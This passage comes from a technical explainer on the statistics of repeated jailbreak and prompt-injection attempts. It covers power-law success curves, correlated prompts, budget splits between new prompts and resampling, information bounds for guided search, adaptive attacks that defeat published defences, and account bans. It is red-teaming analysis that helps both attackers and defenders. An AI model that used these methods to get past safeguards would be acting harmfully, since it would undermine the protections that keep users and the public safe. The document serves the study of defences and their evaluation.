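Their other evidence comes from 128 maths problems, which they used to test Pythia, a family of open models, and from the jailbreaking data of Hughes and colleagues. For each problem or request, −ln of the success rate fell exponentially. The estimated success probabilities also clustered near zero in the way the theory requires. The maths data are probably the better test, because the jailbreaking searches stopped at the first success and so left only one success from which to estimate p. The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues got from the curves and from the distributions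 also agreed less closely for jailbreaking than for maths.

Both theorems concern very large N and very small p, while a test with 10,000 attempts provides little information about requests with p much below 10^−4. It can't distinguish a request with p = 10^−6 from one with p = 0, which would never break. Fitting a power law means assuming that every request can eventually be broken, because the curve rises to 100% as N grows. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their method may eventually jailbreak any request, but add that someone would have to check this at much larger N.

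### A square root without collisions

The usual example of a density with the right shape is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The average p is α/(α + β). A small α puts many requests close to zero. Near zero the factor with β hardly matters, so the density behaves like p^(α − 1) and the theorem applies with b = α. The unbroken share falls as N^(−α). The exact expression is

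U(N) = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)),

which is close to (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) × N^(−α) once N is large.

If α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average p is 1%. The share of requests still unbroken is then 57% after 100 attempts, 7.0% after 10,000 and 0.70% after a million. If every request had p = 0.01, that share would be 37% after 100 attempts and about 2 × 10^−44 after 10,000.

From 10,000 attempts to a million, the unbroken share falls tenfold while the number of attempts grows a hundredfold, so the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts. This square root is unrelated to the one in cryptography's birthday bound, because no step in the calculation compares one completion with another. It appears only because α is one half for this collection of requests. A collection with a different mix of easy and hard requests would give a cube root or no simple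 root at all.

The birthday bound shortens a search, but with α = 0.5 the search takes longer than one would expect from the average p, because each tenfold cut in the unbroken share requires a hundred times as many attempts.

### Does the power law last?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the curve can change from a power law to an exponential at larger N. Marco Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, replies that the curve was never a true power law, and that the exponential may appear only because the test set was too small.

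Halder and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Llama and OLMo models, first with plain harmful requests and then with extra text that automated attack methods had added to the prompt. They call the plain case polynomial growth, which means that the unbroken share falls as a power of N. With the added text it often fell much faster, and they fitted

U(N) ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The power law dominates while N is small compared with 1/μ, and the exponential dominates after that. If μ is 0.001, the exponential factor has little effect at 100 attempts, but by 5,000 it has cut the unbroken share to less than a hundredth of what the power law alone would give.

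Their explanation is that every request has at least a minimum probability, p_min, of being broken on each attempt. They assume that requests vary in how easily they break and that the share of requests close to this minimum follows a power law. From this they prove the formula above, with μ = −ln(1 − p_min), which is nearly p_min when p_min is small. If p_min is zero, the exponential factor disappears and the power law continues indefinitely. On this account, a strong attack gives every request a real chance of breaking, while a weak one leaves some almost perfectly safe.

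The results depended on the model as well as the attack. Success rates clearly departed from a power law for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but stayed close to it for a stronger GPT model. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and on two collections of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench.

*Escaping Alignment* starts from a log-normal distribution of p instead of a Beta distribution. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on AdvBench requests, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Across requests, −ln p roughly followed a bell curve, which makes p roughly log-normal. Very low values of p are rarer in a log-normal distribution than in a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps growing as N increases.

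For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, −ln p has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. If we count a request as broken once N passes 1/p, the unbroken share is about 88% after 10 attempts, 45% after 100, 7.7% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides this share by a larger number (about 2, then 6, then 25), whereas a power law would divide it by the same number each time. In Biroli's long runs, with 10,000 attempts per request, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without levelling off.

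In a blind human check of 500 completions, only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge in these runs, Granite Guardian, were really harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter HarmBench judge. Many of Biroli's success probabilities therefore partly measure how easily a request triggers a false alarm. The exponent drifted upwards under both judges, which makes the drift more believable than the rates.

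The two shapes may be very hard to tell apart on a stronger model. A log-normal distribution with a wide enough spread also fits both published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extrapolated to a million attempts, it leaves about 4% of requests unbroken and the power law leaves about 7%, a difference of about five requests out of 159.

Biroli attributes the exponential to the finite size of the test set. In any finite list of requests that can all break, one has the lowest p. Once N is well past 1/p for that request, it is practically the only one left, and the unbroken share falls exponentially because any single request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with N. The unbroken share in the two-group example also falls exponentially once the easy half has broken. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 400 requests, the exponential decline began after only about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian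 as the judge, but had not begun by 10,000 with the stricter judge.

To test the idea, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. The switch to an exponential came early for small subsets and later for larger ones. If the switch came from a minimum p across all possible requests, it should stop getting later once the subsets were large enough to include requests near that minimum.

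This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Their strongest effects came from automated attacks that build up the added text step by step, and Biroli says the model in *Escaping Alignment* does not cover such attacks. However, a small test set could also produce the pattern they saw. A stronger attack or a weaker model raises the lowest p in the list, which makes the switch to an exponential happen early enough for the experiment to observe.

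Settling this would require repeating the strong attacks on much larger collections of requests to see whether the switch moves to higher N. If it doesn't move, there is a minimum success probability per attempt, p_min, and repeated sampling will break practically any request after a few multiples of 1/p_min attempts. If it keeps moving, the exponential describes only the requests the researchers tested, and others may take far more attempts to break.

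## When are two attempts at the same request not independent?

Two attempts at the same request are not independent when they share a factor that affects their chances of success and is unknown in advance. Most often this is the prompt. If some prompts work far better than others, the result of one attempt makes the same result more likely on a second attempt with the same prompt. Reusing prompts can slow the search on a single request, much as differences between requests slow the rise in the success rate for a whole collection. This happens even if the red team learns nothing from the replies and the provider never reacts.

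### One prompt at temperature 0

A thousand attempts with one prompt at temperature 0 are little more likely to find a jailbreak than a single attempt, because the completions are nearly identical. Hosted models do vary slightly, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to rounding. Models compute with numbers of limited precision, so the order in which the numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so token scores can differ slightly between busy and quiet periods. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the completions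 diverge from there.

The company drew 1,000 completions at temperature 0 from a large Qwen3 model, using a harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always added the numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

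The eighty completions are all different, but they are not eighty independent attempts, because a refusal usually starts in the opening words and these completions all had the same opening words. Hughes and colleagues sent each of their unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 0, and the success rate stayed flat for every text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Changing the prompt between attempts makes up for most of the randomness lost at temperature 0. With 10,000 altered prompts per request, switching from temperature 1 to temperature 0 lowered the success rate by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models.

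### How often a successful prompt works again

At temperature 1, two completions of one prompt can differ completely, but the prompt still affects each one's chance of success. To measure this effect, Hughes and colleagues took altered text prompts that had succeeded once and sent each another 100 times.

| Model | Share of repeats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% |
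| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% |

On average, these prompts succeeded 29% of the time, much more often than new ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half the requests had yielded no success after 250 altered prompts, so for many requests a new prompt's chance must have been well under 1%.

The repeat rate can be turned into an intraclass correlation, a number that is 0 if results from the same prompt are no more alike than results from different prompts, and 1 if every prompt either always works or never does. Let p_a be the success probability of one particular prompt, and let p be its average over all the prompts the red team might write for the request. A prompt with twice the success probability is twice as likely to produce the success that gets it into the experiment. The repeat rate r is therefore a weighted average that favours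 good prompts:

r = (average of p_a²) / p.

For yes-or-no results, the intraclass correlation ρ is the variance of p_a divided by p(1 − p), the variance of a single result. The variance of p_a is the average of p_a² minus p², which is rp − p². So

ρ = (rp − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (r − p) / (1 − p).

When p is tiny, ρ is almost the same as r, so the experiment implies an average correlation of about 0.3, ranging from 0.15 to 0.46 across models. The correlation is lower for easy requests. If a fifth of all new prompts succeed, a repeat rate of 29% gives a correlation of only 0.11, because most of those repeats would have succeeded with any prompt.

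The team also resampled the successful prompts at temperature 0. Most then worked either nearly every time or hardly ever, so the correlation between attempts with the same prompt was close to 1.

### What rewording does

Even ordinary rewording, without random capital letters or scrambled words, can change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each of the 7,725 paraphrases and found that a paraphrase could shift it by several orders of magnitude.

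The table gives their estimates for one request about spreading prejudice against foreigners. The last two columns compare 10,000 completions of the original wording with a single completion of each paraphrase. The final column is a lower bound because it counts only the most harmful paraphrase.

| Model | p, original wording | p, most harmful paraphrase | Chance of success, original × 10,000 | Chance of success, 25 paraphrases × 1 |
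|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 0.19 | 0.9% | at least 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 0.28 | 0.1% | at least 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^−4 | 0.45 | 86% | at least 45% |

For two of the three models, 25 attempts with different wordings do far better than 10,000 attempts with the original one.

Because 10,000 direct samples are too few to measure a probability like 10^−7, the team sampled from deliberately unsafe versions of each model and corrected for how much less likely the real model was to give the same answers. This makes the smallest estimates the least certain. The large estimates are easier to check, and when the team sampled directly from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts. However, these were the best of 25 paraphrases, and a typical one may make much less difference.

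### A thousand attempts on a thousand prompts, or on ten

Suppose that 1% of the prompts a red team might write for a request succeed 30% of the time, and the rest never succeed. The average success probability is p = 0.003, the repeat rate is 30%, and the intraclass correlation is 0.298, close to the average in the experiment with repeated prompts. The team has 1,000 attempts, which it can divide between new prompts and repeats.

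| Prompts | Completions per prompt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 500 | 2 | 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 62% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

If every attempt uses a new prompt, each has the same 0.3% chance of success whatever happened before. The simple formula is then exact, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%. Some prompts are good and most are useless, but only their average success rate affects this result.

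With ten prompts, the chance that none is good is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, and in that case no number of repeats will help. If one of them is good, 100 completions are practically certain to reveal it. The expected number of successes is three in every row of the table, but with ten prompts the team usually gets none, and otherwise gets about 30 or more.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows the same flattening. The center tested prompt injections for five malicious tasks against an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempting each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, it would have risen to practically 100%.

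Repeating a weak attack did not improve it. Even a case with a 10% chance of breaking per attempt has a 93% chance of breaking within 25 attempts, so most of the cases that held out probably had a chance below 10% per attempt. The prompt was only part of the reason, because some of the five tasks were also much harder than others.

### The design effect

Reusing prompts also makes an estimated success rate less precise. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

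1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of completions per prompt. It is the factor by which the variance of the estimate exceeds what the same number of independent attempts would give. If σ² is the variance of one result, m independent results have a total with variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results from the same prompt, which brings the variance to mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

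With 100 completions per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7. A thousand attempts spread over ten prompts therefore estimate p about as precisely as 33 independent attempts. If p is 0.3%, the standard error of the estimate is nearly 1 percentage point instead of 0.17 points.

Putting that 33 into the formula for at least one success gives 9.4% in the example, very close to the correct 9.6%. The two are close only because all the good prompts are equally good and the team repeats each of them many times.

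Another collection of prompts has the same average p and the same correlation, but its success probabilities follow a Beta distribution (α = 0.0071, β = 2.35). Ten of these prompts with 100 completions each have a 25% chance of at least one success, but the shortcut still gives 9.4%. More prompts in this collection have a small chance of working on each completion, and 100 completions can be enough to produce a success. The correlation depends only on the average and variance of the success probabilities, so it can't determine the chance of at least one success, which depends on their whole distribution.

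### New prompts or more completions?

A red team that can make a fixed number of attempts should use a new prompt for each one, provided it draws its prompts at random from the same source. But a new prompt may cost more than another completion of an old one. *Escaping Alignment* treats these as two budgets, N prompts and M completions of each. For a single request, the chance of success is

P(at least one success) = 1 − [average of (1 − p_a)^M]^N.

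The average inside the brackets, taken over prompts, is the chance that a random prompt fails M times in a row. Averaging the probability of success over requests gives the success rate for the whole collection. For a fixed total of N × M attempts, trying each prompt once (M = 1) is never worse than using a larger M, by the same averaging argument that applied to differences between requests.

In Biroli's model, each request sets an upper limit on the success rate of any altered prompt, and each alteration gets a random rate below that limit. If the limit is one success in six, a prompt near it has a fair chance of succeeding within a few completions. A prompt that has failed a dozen times is probably not near the limit, so it is better to use the next attempt on a new prompt.

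Extra completions are therefore about as useful as new prompts until M approaches the inverse of that limit. Based on the fitted values, this turning point is about 2 completions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 8 or 9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 15 for Gemma-2-9B. These numbers come from a judge that raised many false alarms, and the turning point is higher with a stricter judge.

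The best M also depends on how much compute it takes to process a prompt, relative to generating a completion. A model has to process each new prompt before answering it, but further completions of the same prompt can reuse that work. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the plan that needs the least compute uses about four completions per prompt if processing the prompt takes as much compute as one completion, and about nine if it takes four times as much. If it takes less than about a twentieth as much, one completion per prompt is best.

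The work needed to alter a prompt also explains why two experiments seem to give opposite advice. Hughes and colleagues found that after 500 attempts per text request at temperature 1, altered prompts had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of unaltered ones on the three models they compared. Their alterations took almost no work, because a script can scramble letters instantly.

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that use heavy computation to improve a prompt step by step. Across five methods, one step took as much computation as 35 to 392 completions. Attackers had usually used nearly all their computation on these steps and then drawn a single completion at temperature 0. Drawing many completions instead raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation, or achieved the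 same success rate with up to a hundred times less. Matching the standard attacks took the least computation with 100 to 200 completions.

That is far more than the handful that *Escaping Alignment* recommends, but each prompt costs far more. The two experiments agree when the team counts cost instead of attempts. Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks in which each prompt builds on the last, so its exact figures don't apply here.

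Sampling more completions brings diminishing returns. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beyer and colleagues got at least one harmful answer to 46% of unmodified requests with 50 completions each, and to 65% with 1,000. Prompts from one of their optimisation methods reached 84% with 50. Some of the slowdown comes from differences between requests, and some comes from reusing a poor prompt, which is no more likely to work on a later attempt than on the first.

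### Prompts that only look different

A red team can write a thousand different prompts based on only a few ideas. Automated red teaming makes this more likely, because a language model asked for new attacks may keep repeating the same ideas.

The birthday bound applies to exact duplicates, but they are the lesser problem. If a generator picks at random from 10,000 equally likely prompts, there are even odds of a repeat after 118. But the first repeat wastes just one attempt. A run of 1,000 prompts would contain about 950 different ones, and a run of 10,000 would contain about 6,300. A script can also find and remove duplicates before the team sends any prompts.

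Near-duplicates are harder to remove, because comparing the text of two prompts doesn't show whether they will affect the model in the same way. In the worked example, if 1,000 prompts fall into ten groups and every prompt in a group has the same success probability, the team's chance of a success is 9.6%, the same as if it had written ten prompts and sent each 100 times.

Hughes and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much near-copies of a spoken request share. They replayed altered recordings that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the same files worked again 14.6% of the time. When they re-created the alterations, the new files sounded identical but differed slightly in more than half of their waveform values, and the success rate fell to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end lowered it to 2.5%. A near-copy can therefore keep much of a prompt's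 advantage, but a trivial change may also remove most of it.

For text, the same team used GPT-4o to write opening passages that would make a model more likely to comply with the request that followed. The team collected 164 passages, often giving GPT-4o ones that had already worked as starting points. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a single passage succeeded on an average of 5.4% of written requests. If the passages had worked independently and equally well on every request, all 164 together would have succeeded on almost every request. Random draws from the collection succeeded on at most 57.9%. Differences between requests could account for much of that gap, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of similarity between the passages.

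Few studies, even recent ones, seem to measure directly how varied generated attacks are. The nearest evidence comes from Beyer and colleagues, who took the prompts from every step of an attack and sampled 50 completions for each. Of the five methods they tested, only GCG consistently produced better prompts than its first one, though PAIR did so to a lesser extent. For the other three, much of the apparent progress could come from sampling the target again. But two prompts with equal success rates aren't necessarily duplicates, because they may work on different requests.

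The same researchers compared drawing all the completions from the final prompt with spreading them over prompts from earlier steps. If those prompts had been close to independent, spreading the completions should have worked clearly better, but the difference was small. Successive prompts may be near-copies, or the final prompt may have been better, at least for GCG, which would have offset the benefit of variety.

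However, machine-written prompts can vary enough to be useful. A language model wrote all the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues collected, and their success probabilities differed by orders of magnitude even though they had the same meaning and often much the same words. To find out whether a particular set varies enough, a red team can send some of its prompts several times and compare how alike the results are within each prompt, within each group of similar prompts, and across the whole set.

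### Filters that block a whole family

Attempts can also fail together because many providers run a separate filter that checks prompts or completions. If the filter detects a feature that a family of prompts shares, such as scrambled spelling, it may block all of them, however different they are in other ways.

Suppose there is a probability s that the filter blocks the whole family, and that each attempt otherwise succeeds independently with probability p. Then

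P(at least one success in N attempts) = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

The chance of at least one success never rises above 1 − s, however large N becomes. With s = 0.9 and p = 0.001, 10,000 attempts from one family have a 10% chance. Ten families with 1,000 attempts each have a 48% chance if the filter blocks each family independently. If one filter rule covers all ten, the chance falls back to 10%.

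Hughes and colleagues saw something similar with Cygnet, a hosted model from Gray Swan. Cygnet used a published defence called circuit breaking, which interrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, and other defences that the company did not disclose. Altered prompts had jailbroken an open model with circuit breaking on 52% of requests, but up to 6,000 attempts per request jailbroke Cygnet on only 5%.

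The team then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text, but kept the same method of altering requests. The success rate rose to 67%. Thousands of earlier failures had therefore depended largely on one shared condition, which this change removed for most requests. This doesn't prove that a filter was responsible, since the new instructions may also have made the model itself more willing to answer. Either way, the earlier attempts all used the same instructions, and altering the requests further would not have tested different ones.

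## What changes when attackers learn and defenders respond?

Attackers who learn from their failures often need fewer attempts, while defenders who ban accounts or patch the model can make a search harder or stop it. Either way, the success probability p changes during the search, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that p stays constant.

### Blind search and guided search

If exactly one prompt in 2^20 (about a million) would jailbreak a model, an attacker who draws prompts at random and learns nothing from the replies needs about 727,000 attempts for a 50% chance of finding it. If each reply revealed which half of the remaining prompts contained the jailbreak, 20 replies would be enough to identify it.

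The second figure is an idealised limit, since no real model answers questions like that. An ordinary refusal rules out one prompt and leaves about a million others. Information theory measures the difference in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. Identifying one prompt among 2^20 takes 20 bits. If the attacker learns only whether a random prompt succeeded, the average information per reply is

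−p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

which is about 0.00002 bits for p = 2^−20. At that rate, 20 bits take nearly a million replies.

Real guided searches fall somewhere in between. They depend on replies that show whether one failed prompt came closer to succeeding than another. If a change to a prompt doubles its success probability from one in a million to two in a million, a few hundred plain refusals won't reveal the improvement. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that scoring attempts only as successes or failures essentially turns a guided search into a random one. The paper's own search program also used the text of the replies and a rating from another model.

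A program can still learn from yes-or-no replies if it makes enough queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that got past two commercial safeguards this way, with about 660,000 queries against one and 800,000 against the other. These totals are close to 727,000 only by coincidence. On a simpler test classifier, the attack's guided search progressed far faster than random sampling.

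### The information bound

Kaneko and Baldwin turn this idea into a general rule, which says that the number of queries needed is roughly

N ≈ log2(1/ε)/I.

Here I is the mutual information between a reply and what the attacker wants to find out, meaning the average number of useful bits per reply. The tolerated chance of failure, ε, has the same role as d in the blind-search formula, ln(1/d)/p. For a 95% chance of success, ε is 0.05 and log2(1/ε) is about 4.3.

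In the example, substituting p = 2^−20 for ε and one bit for I also gives exactly 20, but only because the number of possible prompts happens to equal 1/p. The rarity of jailbreaks affects the rule through I, because a reply that is almost always a refusal carries very little information.

The argument behind the rule is easier to follow with K equally likely possibilities. The attacker starts with log2(K) bits of uncertainty, and N replies remove at most N × I of them. A standard result called Fano's inequality says that an attacker who wants to be wrong no more than a share ε of the time must learn at least (1 − ε) log2(K) − 1 bits. Hence

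N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2(K) − 1)/I.

With K = 2^20 and ε = 0.05, the numerator is 18. If each reply reveals one bit, the attacker needs at least 18 queries. If each reveals 0.00002 bits, the minimum is about 880,000. Blind sampling takes about 3.1 million attempts for a 95% chance of success, so the bound gives the right order of magnitude but not an exact forecast.

The shorter rule is not always a strict minimum. If the attacker wants the answer to one yes-or-no question and a single reply reveals it with certainty, one query is enough, but the rule gives nearly seven with ε = 0.01 and I = 1. The rule works better as a guide to how the number of queries changes when each reply carries a small amount of noisy information.

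Kaneko and Baldwin tested it on seven models and three tasks, including jailbreaking, with a limit of 2,000 queries per attack. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, describes this drop as going from thousands to hundreds to dozens.

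For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the estimated information halved the number of queries needed, as the rule predicts. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts needed far more queries and did not follow the rule, because they did not use the extra information. Lowering the temperature slowed the adaptive attacks, since less varied answers revealed less information.

### Defences tested against fixed attacks

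A defence can look strong if the people testing it only replay old attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported with attack success rates near zero, but most of the new rates were above 90%. Hughes and colleagues' altered prompts had broken one of these defences, circuit breaking, on 52% of requests, and the adaptive attack broke it on 100%.

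Some of the tests used prompt injection against AI agents and recorded the number of attempts. In the table, Spotlighting marks the text that the agent should trust, and PIGuard is a filter that looks for injections. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions in the two runs.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
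|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The medians leave out scenarios where the search found nothing in 800 attempts, so they make the harder combinations look easier than they were. Even so, a fixed-attack rate of 0% was little help in predicting how many attempts an adaptive attacker would need.

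Newer defences show the same pattern. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on the SnapGuard defence succeeded 15.9% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time. Attacks had less room to improve where the fixed versions already worked well. Against DeAction, for example, the success rate on the same agent rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%.

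Adaptive attackers usually get more attempts as well as more feedback, and extra attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a detector that blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages. With up to 64 adaptive attempts per task, the attacker still succeeded on 84.18% of 1,024 tasks, compared with 93.55% when there was no detector. If each page independently had a 5.47% chance of getting past the detector, at least one of 64 would do so 97% of the time. The agent may not obey a page that gets past the detector, but repetition alone could explain much of the detector's failure.

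To separate learning from repetition, researchers have to give every method the same number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 jailbreaking methods, with up to 100 calls to the target model per request. The random alterations that Hughes and colleagues used, which do not adapt to the target's replies, had an average success rate of 81.3%, higher than six of the seven methods in which a language model guided the search.

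The result depended heavily on the target. On GPT-4o, a guided method called TAP succeeded on 85% of requests and random alterations succeeded on 54.5%. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, TAP succeeded on only 22.5% and random alterations on 71%. Another guided method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 92% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B but only 16% on gpt-oss-120b. He and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss's refusals are so uniform that AutoDAN-Turbo can learn little from them, which is what the information bound would predict.

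Which method did better also depended on the number of calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded more often than random alterations after five calls (60.5% versus 43.5%) but less often after a hundred (91.5% versus 96%). Learning can therefore save attempts early in a search without giving a higher success rate at the end.

### Attackers of different ability

The guided methods in that comparison used a fairly small attacker model, with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested four guided methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. It counted an attack as successful on a given request if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

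Success depended on the gap between the two scores. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, the gap is

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)),

and the typical fitted relation was

ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

By this formula, against a target that scores 50%, an attacker that scores 30% breaks about 9% of requests, one that scores 50% breaks 31%, and one that scores 62% breaks 51%. If every request were equally hard and all 25 attempts were independent, those rates would mean success probabilities of about 0.4%, 1.5% and 2.8% per attempt. Neither condition holds exactly, but the attackers clearly don't all have the same p.

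The formula describes a trend with exceptions. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, perhaps because of heavier safety training. The formula also implies that p can rise even when the target model stays the same, because attackers can switch to a better model of their own.

Human attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, three participants tried all 29 scenarios that the researchers also gave to their search program. The best of the three broke 75% of them, the program broke 69%, and the other two participants broke fewer than the program did. Together, the competition's participants broke all 29.

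This makes it risky to forecast public attacks from a small team of testers. Suppose one person in a hundred succeeds on 1% of attempts and everyone else always fails, so the average p is 10^−4. Ten random testers who make 1,000 attempts each have a 9.6% chance of at least one success, because the group probably has no skilled member. If 1,000 people make ten attempts each, the total is again 10,000, but the chance is 62%. The same problem arises when many attempts share a prompt instead of a person.

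### One jailbreak, many requests

Panfilov and colleagues also note that human attackers apply a trick that worked on one request to others. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines as an easy way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as it would without restrictions. Once someone finds one, p can jump from almost zero to a high value for many requests at once.

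You can't tell from the average success rate whether this can happen. For example, suppose a red team makes 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking only the request it targets, the expected share of broken requests is 9.5%. The expected share is also 9.5% if each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak and nothing else works.

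In the first case, the team will almost certainly break at least one request, and usually between about 4 and 15. In the second case, it has a 90.5% chance of breaking none and a 9.5% chance of breaking all 100. Because the 100 requests in the second case all succeed or fail together, they provide no more evidence than a single request with 10,000 attempts.

Something close to the second case has happened with real safeguards. In about 3,700 hours of testing, people found only one fully universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful prompts and answers. An automated search by Davies and colleagues later found jailbreaks that got past a version of the classifiers and also worked on questions not used in the search. People can also share a universal jailbreak, so a user who would never have found it may need only one attempt.

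### What account bans do

Defenders can respond to individual users or to the attack itself. He et al. cite policies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as evidence that unlimited attempts are unrealistic. Providers set quotas and rate limits, and may warn, restrict or suspend users who repeatedly send harmful prompts. They don't seem to publish the chance that a single attempt leads to a ban, so the figures below are only illustrative.

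Suppose each attempt has a success probability of p = 10^−4 and, independently, a chance b = 10^−2 of getting the account banned. An account lasts about 100 attempts on average. The chance that it produces a success before the ban takes effect is

p/(p + b − pb),

which is 0.99%. A 95% chance of at least one success therefore takes about 300 accounts. Together they make about 30,000 attempts, the same number as without any bans.

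| Chance of a ban per attempt | Average attempts per account | Accounts for a 95% chance | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 31 | about 30,000 |
| 1% | 100 | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| 10% | 10 | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 100% | 1 | about 30,000 | about 30,000 |

These bans make the search more expensive, but the total barely changes because a new account has the same p as the old one. Bans can still stop an attacker who can't replace the accounts. If identity checks limit someone to 20 accounts, the chance of ever succeeding is only 18%.

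Bans usually depend on earlier behaviour, but this doesn't always change how many accounts an attacker needs. If a provider bans every account after exactly 100 harmful prompts, the attacker still needs about 300 accounts, because each lasts 100 attempts. However, if the prompts most likely to work are also the most likely to trigger a ban, p can fall. If the system cuts off half of the attempts that would have succeeded before the answer arrives, the attacker needs about 60,000 attempts and 600 accounts.

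Guided searches that need many queries are particularly exposed to bans. With a 1% chance of a ban per query, Davies and colleagues' searches would have used up about 6,600 and 8,000 accounts. The searches ran on accounts exempt from bans, and the researchers expected repeated flags to get an ordinary account banned.

That is why both Davies and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute recommend monitoring patterns across many interactions, as well as checking each one separately. Each extra attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed, but it also adds to the evidence available for detection. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of an ordinary user's prompts and 10% of an attacker's. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but after 100 prompts the attacker has a 98% chance of at least five flags, while an ordinary user's chance is less than one in ten million if the false alarms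 are independent.

### Rate limits and patches

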